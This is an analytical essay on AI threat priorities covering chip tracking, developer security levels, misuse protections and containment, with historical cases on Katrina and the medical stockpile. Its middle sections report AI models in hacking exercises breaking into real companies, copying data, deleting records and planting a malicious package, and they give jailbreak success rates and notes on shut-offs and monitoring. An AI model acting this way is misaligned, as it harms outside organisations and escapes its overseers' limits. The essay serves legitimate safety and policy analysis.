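The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later recalled that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not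 respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for customers who cooperate, but this leaves open whether the tool would work against an owner who tampers with the chip.

### What other hardware measures could do

Engineers have proposed several other ways to control chips after a sale. Usage metering counts a chip's calculations. Workload attestation produces a signed record of the program a chip has run. Limits on linking prevent owners from joining large numbers of chips with the fast connections needed to train the most advanced models. Remote disabling stops a chip, for instance by requiring a licence that expires unless renewed.

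| Measure | Diversion | Theft of model weights | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Shows that a chip is still near its approved site | Does not prevent copying | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Usage metering | Limits a smuggled chip that needs a fresh allowance | No direct effect | May reveal a large training run, but not a small harmful job | May reveal unexpected heavy use |
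| Workload attestation | May show that a chip is running unapproved work | Lets a developer withhold weights from unapproved machines | Can confirm that a model's misuse protections are in place | Can reveal an unapproved program |
| Limits on linking | Makes smuggled chips less useful for large training runs | Encrypted links protect weights as they pass between chips | Hinders training, but not use of a finished model | Hinders large unapproved training runs |
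| Remote disabling | Makes a smuggled chip useless | Stops a thief using that chip | Stops a user whom someone has identified | Can serve as a shut-off |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who has copied them needs chips to run the model, so any measure that keeps chips from the thief helps a little, but it doesn't delete the copy.

In a paper that grew out of a workshop in August 2024, O'Gara and colleagues list misuse, military use, loss of control and export controls among their reasons for studying hardware. Yet the measure that Nvidia has deployed and Congress is considering mainly addresses diversion, partly because diversion is the leading threat and partly because checking where a chip is located is easier than checking what it is computing.

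Ansari assessed 20 hardware measures on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies can already use their billing records to see who is using many chips. They can also measure electricity use, although this alone does not distinguish AI training from other work such as a climate simulation. Programs that analyse activity inside data centres have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against users who disguise their work.

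Meters inside the chips need more research. One design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors apiece. They would account for at most 0.5% of the transistors on a chip with 80 billion, so space is not the main difficulty. Designers must also stop owners from removing the meter or making it give false readings. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for its calculations, but engineers made them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. According to an estimate in Ansari's assessment, developing a metering system would take 18 months to four years and deploying it widely would take another four, or roughly five to eight years in all.

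According to the assessment, the measures most useful for verifying an international treaty are also the least mature. By the time they are ready, chipmaking may have spread to more companies and countries, some of which might refuse to install them. Ansari also argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than tamper-proof hardware. The IAEA's seals on nuclear containers work the same way.

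The right design depends on the threat. A licence that lasts 30 days may be adequate against smuggling, because few people would pay full price for a chip that stops working within a month. But if an AI system stops obeying its operators, its chips would have to shut off within minutes, and the system must not be able to renew the licence itself.

### Objections to controls inside the chip

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This argument is most persuasive against remote disabling. An attacker who stole the power to issue licences could unlock smuggled chips, and one who blocked renewals could stop chips that a hospital relied on. A location check carries less risk, since the chip only has to sign a number and nobody needs the ability to switch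 it off. However, it still adds software that receives outside messages, and attackers might exploit that software.

Privacy is another concern. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use hardware controls for surveillance and that companies have trade secrets to protect. A bare location check reveals little more than a distance and the fact that the chip is working. Attestation reveals more, although designers can limit a report to agreed facts, such as total computation, without disclosing the model or its data. Foreign customers may not trust an American company's promise to limit reports this way. Huang told the Senate that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence.

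The chip industry also fears losing exports if the Chip Security Act passes. Three companies that make location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, replied in a letter to congressional leaders that reliable checks would increase sales and speed up licences. Sputnik reports that the companies acknowledged they would benefit. O'Gara and colleagues, who have no product to sell, argue similarly that if officials could see where chips had gone, they would have less reason to restrict whole countries through which smugglers might pass.

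The November rule shows the drawback of the alternative, since an honest buyer in Malaysia now needs a licence partly because of what other buyers might do. But the promised increase in sales depends on officials relaxing the rules for chips that pass their checks. O'Gara and colleagues themselves expect governments to demand very high confidence before rolling back export controls.

### A chip that passes every test

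Suppose a company in Singapore legally buys a server full of advanced chips and never moves it. The chips respond to every location check in a third of a millisecond.

On Monday the company rents the server to a small trading firm, which secretly passes the computing time to a Chinese military laboratory. On Tuesday a criminal with a valid account uses it to search for weaknesses in hospital networks. On Wednesday another customer runs a model whose weights were stolen from an AI company. On Thursday an AI agent working for an honest customer starts copying itself to other machines, and its operators can't stop it.

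The server correctly passes on all four days because it is still in Singapore. The new remote-access rule targets only Monday's user, and it can be applied only if the laboratory gets enough computing power to count as "significant" and somebody discovers who is behind the trading firm.

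## Do AI developers' protections cover theft, misuse and loss of control equally?

Controls on chips leave AI developers to do most of the work of protecting against model theft, misuse and loss of control. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they intend to do if a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median score was 18%.

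The study found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research questions instead of measures they would take. The scores reflect only what the companies had put in writing, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. But protections against theft and misuse are still much easier to check than protections against loss of control. Security experts have a five-level scale for protection against theft, and testers can estimate how much effort it takes to defeat misuse protections. There is no accepted measure for protection against loss of control.

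### Five levels of security against theft

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or rules. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five levels of security against such theft in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Each level describes the attackers that the defences should stop, as the design basis threat does for a nuclear plant.

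| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state agencies, in most of their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The same agencies when stealing the model is a top priority |

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A company has to block every route that a given attacker could use, so strong network security is not enough for level 4 if a spy could bribe a technician. Level 5 is the hardest to verify. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and a company can't easily hire testers who know unpublished techniques.

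Company frameworks connect these levels to what a model can do. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended level 2 for models with some weapons-related abilities and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. The higher level makes sense if states would try hardest to steal a model that could speed up their own research. But level 2 is meant to stop opportunistic thieves, and an organised criminal group might also want a model that could help with a weapon.

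Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also recommends roughly level 4 for models that can automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For models that could only help people with basic scientific training produce known weapons, it calls for precautions against opportunistic theft.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is stronger for pauses than for security, because a company that pauses falls behind its competitors, but protecting its weights helps it keep its lead. Security does slow researchers down, though, and a thief who cannot get into Anthropic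 might steal a similar model from another developer.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is not the same as RAND's level 3. In May 2025 the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Until then it had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state.

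Anthropic justified the change by its threat model. The standard was meant partly to keep large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought these people were more likely to get such a model by defeating its misuse protections than by stealing the weights, and that few employees would be capable of theft. The standard also applied to models that could do some AI research by themselves. With these models, Anthropic mainly feared that the AI would sabotage the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

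The first part of this reasoning, that the risk is low because there are few potential thieves, holds only if a thief keeps the weights private. One insider who published them would give everybody a model without safeguards. RAND's scale is stricter about insiders. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists them alongside crime syndicates among the attackers that level 3 should stop.

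For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic now recommends much more protection against insiders. Under its July 2026 policy, a developer with such a model would probably need controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to bypass the company's rules for using it.

### How secure the weights are now

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) also gives the rating as "at or just below" level 3, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both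 companies below it. Under either rating, neither company could reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that their security was well below what they needed against China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match their warnings about risk, and that they should be required to do more.

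Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, since outsiders can overlook defences as well as weaknesses, but Anthropic's own August risk report supports the broader conclusion. According to Faisal, the report described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using a series of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope". It acknowledged that security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, and said that no leading developer meets that standard. Anthropic says it is investing heavily to reach it. If one of its models crossed a threshold for level 4 today, the company would be at least one level short of its own recommendation.

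Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that both companies are recruiting people who know how governments spy. Former intelligence officers are an obvious choice for this threat, but most of their experience is with human adversaries, and they may bring their old threat model with them, as the experts who designed cash machines did.

### Four layers against misuse

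Developers usually combine several protections against misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Filters are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block anything dangerous. Account checks help the company identify its users, so it can give a vaccine laboratory access that it denies to strangers, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. With restricted release, the company offers a model only to selected users or doesn't release it at all.

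Suppose that refusal training and a filter each stop 90% of dangerous requests and work independently. Together they let through 1 request in 100. A user who can make 100 different attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls below 10%.

This calculation no longer holds if someone finds what testers call a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that defeats the protections on almost any request. Only one person has to find it, and that person can then share it.

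FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard universal jailbreaks are to find. In July 2026, the researchers tested four models with requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area.

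| Model | Found in 1,000 random attempts | Found in 500 attempts guided by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so a beginner would probably pay more. Even so, $58 is not much of an obstacle for a terrorist group. The results for Claude and GPT show that much stronger protections are possible, but not that these models are safe. When 1,000 random attempts all fail, up to about 3 in every 1,000 combinations could still work, at 95% confidence. The testers had more than 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 might work. They also didn't try more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's answers.

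Protections can also be uneven within one model. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they found about as many as in Grok 4.3 or more. The developer may have concentrated on biological weapons, though the test can't show why the results changed.

Timm and colleagues warn that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker could try another. Such threat substitution limits how much one company can reduce the total risk by itself.

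Criminals have already misused commercially available models. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It argues that attackers using AI to work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources are a greater danger than AI inventing new hacking tools. Anthropic can document only the misuse it detects, so these cases do not show how much its protections missed.

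### How long restricted release can work

Anthropic sells its strongest public model in two forms. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities.

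An article in CyberScoop argues that controls on access to such models can only be temporary, because other companies soon catch up. OpenAI objects to limiting advanced cyber abilities to a few selected organisations, since banks, software companies, local governments and many others also have to defend themselves. It prefers broad access with controls.

Both objections are reasonable, but a temporary restriction can still be useful. If defenders get a model six months before criminals have anything similar, they can use it to find and repair flaws in their software. The benefit depends on how many defenders get access and how quickly they repair the flaws.

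### When anyone can download the model

Filters and account checks work only while users have to access the model through the developer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it without these protections, and the developer can't recall the copies. Refusal training stays in the model, but a user who has the weights can train it further, which may weaken or remove the refusals.

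A thief with stolen weights is in the same position, so misuse protections also depend on security against theft.

A developer that plans to publish its weights can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

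The removal had a measurable effect, but the new model kept about 83% of the improvement over its predecessor, probably because writing software well takes many of the same skills as finding flaws in it. The method might work better against weapons that require particular facts with few other uses. It also deprives defenders of some help with the same subject.

### Tests that reached real companies

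In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes calls for regulation and for different ways of testing advanced models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models, according to *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure* (Young, 2026). Anthropic found a fourth in August. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

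In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of its four incidents. All happened in hacking exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Developers use these exercises to learn how well a model can hack, and so how useful it might be to a criminal.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |
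| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software library, then used a password or key leaked from a computer that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |

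The exercises were intended to measure the risk of misuse, and their instructions described each one as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic had left off the filters that come with its released models, which is normal in such tests because filters would hide what the model can do. That was reasonable as long as the test computers were isolated. But an outside partner had built the exercises, and a misconfiguration left the computers connected to the internet. With the filters off, there were few other safeguards, so the test created a risk of loss of control.

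Whether the incidents count as loss of control depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The models went beyond the limits that the testers thought they had set. Nobody tried to stop them, because nobody knew this was happening. Yet each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, plenty of time to intervene, and Anthropic did not discover the first incident, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. The models did not hide what they were doing or pursue any goal beyond the exercise.

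### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

At first, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation and the company believed them. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

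Different diagnoses lead to different countermeasures. An operational failure calls for a better-configured network, while a reckless model also needs better training. Anthropic still believes isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It has made its test environments more secure, added monitoring, and set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without cyber filters. It has also added tests for recklessness and for biased reasoning about evidence, because its earlier checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

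Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside a simulation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Isolation would not have helped, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

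OpenAI's changes focus on containment. A research model gained limited internet access in September, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review and a written safety argument with evidence before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

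A shut-off that works in 35 seconds should be fast enough for most emergencies, but only if someone notices them. In October, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported weaknesses in how both companies monitor the AI agents they use internally. OpenAI says it now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

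### Low risk because of limited ability

In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of protections and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

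Anthropic's policy allows a developer to argue that a model is safe largely because its abilities are limited, while catastrophic sabotage is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer should add monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access, and evidence that it is not inclined to deceive.

It is hard to know when the early stage has ended. Developers that rely on a model's limits need tests that can still find those limits. In August, Anthropic had a stronger internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. Axios reports that the company admitted being less confident in its assessment of this model than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

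Anthropic describes alignment and monitoring as unsettled science. It supports a coordinated, verifiable slowdown in developing the most advanced models, to give safety research time to catch up.

### Protections that stop at the public product

Employees, testers and contractors often use models without the protections that apply to public customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. Anthropic said its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

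In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable. They could use it for about two weeks without filters to block biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors were insiders, and a filter on the public product could not have stopped them.

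Keeping a model private reduces misuse by customers but does not prevent theft or loss of control. An unreleased model may be a more attractive target for thieves because it is stronger than any model they could pay to use.

Anthropic's periodic risk reports cover every model it has released. Its policy requires them to cover an internal model only if that model significantly increases the risk of sabotage by the AI or of automated AI research. The policy does not separately list the risk that contractors might misuse an internal model to make a biological weapon.

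California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use as well as public products. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. These fines give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to commit to less in them.

### Secrecy and outside review

Defences against theft can make it harder for outsiders to check the other protections. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to research know-how, which a company can lose even if its weights are secure. It identifies 44 ways others could obtain this knowledge. Some of it could leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so a company that takes this threat seriously will be careful about what it shows anyone, including safety reviewers.

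In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. The company says some information relevant to its risk assessments is too sensitive to share more widely.

Under this policy, outside reviewers can see almost everything and may publish criticism that does not reveal confidential details. But the policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's oversight trust can also request a review. The company can arrange reviews voluntarily, as it did with METR, and has given METR wide access to records and staff to investigate the test incidents.

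Access to unpublished material can change a reviewer's conclusions. In METR's October review, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made METR less confident in the company's protections. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies had not required METR to leave out anything important to its conclusions.

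The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with publishing a lot of new information that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. This favourable view assumes the company isn't silently leaving out the worst of it. The public can't check this, but a reviewer with full access can, without publishing anything useful to a thief.

### Measures that serve several threats

Limits on outgoing data can help against both theft and loss of control. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the developer lets only 50 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold the weights, copying them takes 40 days, which gives defenders time to notice and respond. The limit would slow a model trying to copy itself elsewhere just as much. Stelling and colleagues put both dangers under one heading,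 containment.

A daily limit would not have prevented Anthropic's test incidents, because a malicious software package can be very small. Those tests needed a complete block on outside connections. Neither measure does much against misuse by customers, since the developer has to send them the model's answers.

Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, which are meant to stop malicious users, would also have blocked the three test incidents it studied in depth. A developer could therefore keep such filters on during more of its internal work and turn them off only for tests that need them off.

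Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of outside attackers, dishonest employees and misbehaving models. The records would help against all three, but they would also put much of the company's research in one place, where a spy could steal it.

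## Why does one threat crowd out others, and when is that justified?

AI developers' work on theft and misuse has produced more results than their work on loss of control, partly because theft and misuse are easier to measure. Governments also guard against some threats more than others, and in two American cases investigators later obtained enough budgets, memos and testimony to explain why. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress gave most federal grants for emergency services to counterterrorism programmes. Before COVID-19, the national stockpile of medical supplies held large amounts of anthrax vaccine and few masks.

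### What narrows attention

A vivid threat can seem larger than a broader one that includes it. Johnson and colleagues, in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), asked people what they would pay for life insurance on a flight. On average, they offered $14.12 for a policy that covered only terrorism and $12.03 for one that covered death for any reason, although the second also covers terrorism. The payments were hypothetical, but a government that sets budgets according to public alarm could make the same mistake.

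Alarm about a threat also fades. Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) tracked flood insurance across the United States and found that purchases jumped in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to their old level, although the risk of another flood had not fallen.

A law passed during alarm about a threat can remain in force after the alarm fades. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast argued in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006) that merging 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security pushed them to take resources from older duties, such as preparing for natural disasters, because they did not get enough money to do the new security work as well.

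Ease of measurement can have a similar effect. In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom used a mathematical model to show that employees paid for results on an easily measured task will neglect tasks that are harder to measure. The model describes individual employees, so it is only a rough guide to agencies, but a manager who must report to Congress every year has a similar reason to prefer things that can be counted.

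There is less evidence on liability. In 1985, security planners at the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, warned that someone could drive a bomb into the public garage, and recommended closing it to the public. The authority kept it open, and attackers set off a bomb there in 1993. A jury later held the authority 68% responsible, but New York's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011 because the authority had government immunity. The case gives managers a reason to defend against any threat their advisers have put in writing, but also a reason to ask for less in writing.

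Secrecy and suppliers had little to do with the choices before Katrina. Both matter more in the history of the stockpile.

### Emergency grants before Hurricane Katrina

The government created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 partly to keep disaster preparation and response in one organisation. In 2002 Congress moved FEMA into the Department of Homeland Security. According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, the law assigned preparation for terrorism to a separate office and left other disasters to FEMA. That office came from the Justice Department and had a background in law enforcement. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, then moved most preparedness grants to the same office, over the written objections of FEMA's director, Michael Brown.

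GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), published the month before Katrina, reported that Congress provided almost $2.4 billion for three grant programmes aimed at terrorism and about $960 million for grant programmes covering all hazards in the 2005 budget year. The terrorism programmes therefore received about 71% of the money. The two largest had grown from about $130 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion, while grants for all hazards grew more slowly.

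The timing suggests that the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted the emphasis on terrorism. The emphasis persisted because Congress had written terrorism into the legal purposes of the three programmes, so officials could not simply move the money to floods.

The 71% figure exaggerates the neglect of natural disasters. DHS had listed 36 capabilities that emergency services needed, and GAO found that 30 of them were useful in both terrorist attacks and other disasters. Radios bought for responding to a bombing, for example, also work in a hurricane. DHS officials pointed out that their 2004 grants had paid for more than $1 billion of equipment with both uses, including $925 million for communications.

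But local officials could buy equipment for natural disasters only if it was also useful against terrorism. *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a House of Representatives inquiry, describes how Terry Ebbert, the head of homeland security in New Orleans, unsuccessfully requested inexpensive flat-bottomed boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods. Alabama officials said the grant rules required almost all of their 50 or so exercises a year to involve terrorism, even though they were often practising evacuation and shelter.

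Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) puts the death toll at more than 1,500. FEMA's urban search and rescue teams had no water rescue capability.

### What the inquiries blamed

The inquiries did not treat the focus on terrorism as the main cause. The House investigators concluded that "passivity did the most damage", CBS News reported. They also blamed the separation of preparation from response, the loss of experienced staff and the decline of FEMA's emergency teams. When the storm hit, about 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant.

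*The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate investigators' report, found no evidence that moving FEMA into DHS was itself a problem. The investigators thought a large department could give FEMA more help, but they criticised the decision to take preparedness away from it, as well as poor leadership and a shortage of money. DHS had turned down FEMA's request for $100 million for catastrophe planning in 2004. Brown claimed that DHS had also cut FEMA's basic budget by 14.8%, but DHS officials replied that much of this money had moved with the work it paid for.

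The White House inquiry found fault with emergency plans at every level of government, according to Nextgov's *White House* (2006). Yet Government Executive's *White House* (2006) reports that the inquiry supported removing all preparedness work from FEMA, which the Senate investigators called a mistake. The last part of that change can't have caused the failures in August 2005, because it took effect only that October. In *The Senate's Katrina Report Draft*, Carafano (2006) nevertheless saw all three inquiries as concluding that the government had paid too little attention to preparing for catastrophes.

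FEMA had also failed before the move. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, a review described the agency as "a patient in triage" and suggested abolishing it if Congress and the president would not reform it. It improved under a director with emergency experience, which Brown largely lacked when he joined. The focus on terrorism probably made the response to Katrina worse, but leadership, staffing and organisation changed over the same few years, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

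### Anthrax vaccine and masks

The law explains the stockpile's contents much less well. The government set up the stockpile in 1999 to prepare for biological and chemical attacks. Congress broadened it in 2002, after the anthrax letters, to include medical devices and other supplies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023). The stockpile's managers were therefore free to buy masks for a pandemic.

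From 2010 to 2018, anthrax vaccine took more than 40% of the U.S. medical stockpile's budget, which averaged $560 million a year, according to The New York Times' *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an ‘Extraordinary Burden’ on the U.S.’s Troubled Stockpile* (2021). GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) covers 2015 to 2021 and includes purchases from other funds but not COVID-19 relief money. By that measure, about three-quarters of spending on medical products went to anthrax and smallpox. Protective equipment, which includes masks, received about $6 million, or 0.1%.

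The stockpile had handed out masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced them. In 2015 the government approved a plan to buy tens of millions of N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, but only with money left over from higher priorities, and none was left. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile had 12 million N95s. It later set a goal of 300 million.

The target for anthrax vaccine was 75 million doses. Kenneth Bernard, then a White House adviser, told The New York Times that officials chose it in a meeting after the 2001 attacks, where someone could not imagine an attack on more than three cities at once. The officials estimated that three large cities would have 25 million people, each needing three doses. They meant the figure as a starting point, but it was still guiding purchases a decade later. Managers can easily measure progress toward such a target by counting the doses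 they have and the doses they still need.

Later analysis gave officials reasons to buy less anthrax vaccine. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and ordinary antibiotics are the main treatment after exposure. A 2007 study for the government estimated that prompt antibiotics would prevent more than 80% of serious illnesses after a large outdoor attack, and that adding the vaccine would cut serious illnesses by another 4%. In 2010, after the flu pandemic, a federal review concluded that the government could not afford to spend so much on one threat. In 2015 the stockpile's managers themselves recommended buying less.

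The supplier, Emergent BioSolutions, opposed this. It spent an average of $3 million a year on lobbying, and more than $4 million in 2015. A Senate committee encouraged officials to maintain their purchases, and they bought another $300 million worth. The lobbying figures alone don't prove that Emergent changed anyone's mind, but two former officials said that in 2016 the government added $100 million to its order after Emergent insisted that it needed the sales to stay in business. A year later the company spent about $200 million in cash to buy two other products for the stockpile.

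Fear of another attack also still mattered. Nicole Lurie, who led the group that advised on purchases, recalled that Republicans in Congress were accusing the Obama administration of being soft on terrorism, which made cuts to anthrax vaccine particularly risky.

Secrecy probably protected these choices from outside criticism. The government rarely published the stockpile's contracts or inventory, so hospitals couldn't easily learn that nobody had replaced the masks. But secrecy can't explain why better-informed officials and senators kept buying the vaccine.

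### The officials' and supplier's defence

Officials gave GAO several reasons for the spending, none involving lawsuits. Anthrax and smallpox had been priorities for years, and products against them already existed, while products for some other threats were still in development. The products also expire (one anthrax vaccine lasts four years), so a large stock is expensive to maintain even if it never grows.

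Their strongest reason was that these vaccines have no commercial market. If the government stopped buying, the only manufacturer might close its production line, and the country could not reopen it quickly after an attack. Masks have many buyers and several manufacturers. It makes sense for a public reserve to concentrate on things that nobody else will pay to keep available. But in a pandemic, every hospital in the world wants masks in the same month, and an ordinary market does not keep enough spare capacity for that.

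Emergent argued that the government should spend more on preparedness overall and that it would be wrong to "partially fund everything at a low level". Robert Kadlec, who ran the stockpile under President Trump and had once consulted for Emergent, asked the White House budget office for mask money in 2018 and did not get it. He was unwilling to cut spending on anthrax vaccine to pay for masks. After leaving office, he admitted, "If I could spend less on anthrax replenishment, I could buy more N95s."

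At an assumed price of $1 each, the extra $100 million for vaccine in 2016 would have bought 100 million masks, more than eight times what the stockpile had in 2020. Masks expire too, and even 100 million would not have lasted the whole pandemic, but they would have given factories more time to increase production.

### When concentration makes sense

Emergent's point about funding everything at a low level is right for some countermeasures. A half-built fence doesn't keep people out, and a factory that can't cover its costs makes no vaccine. If two defences each need $10 million before they work and the total budget is $10 million, splitting the money means neither works. Partial funding is still useful for masks, because each mask protects somebody.

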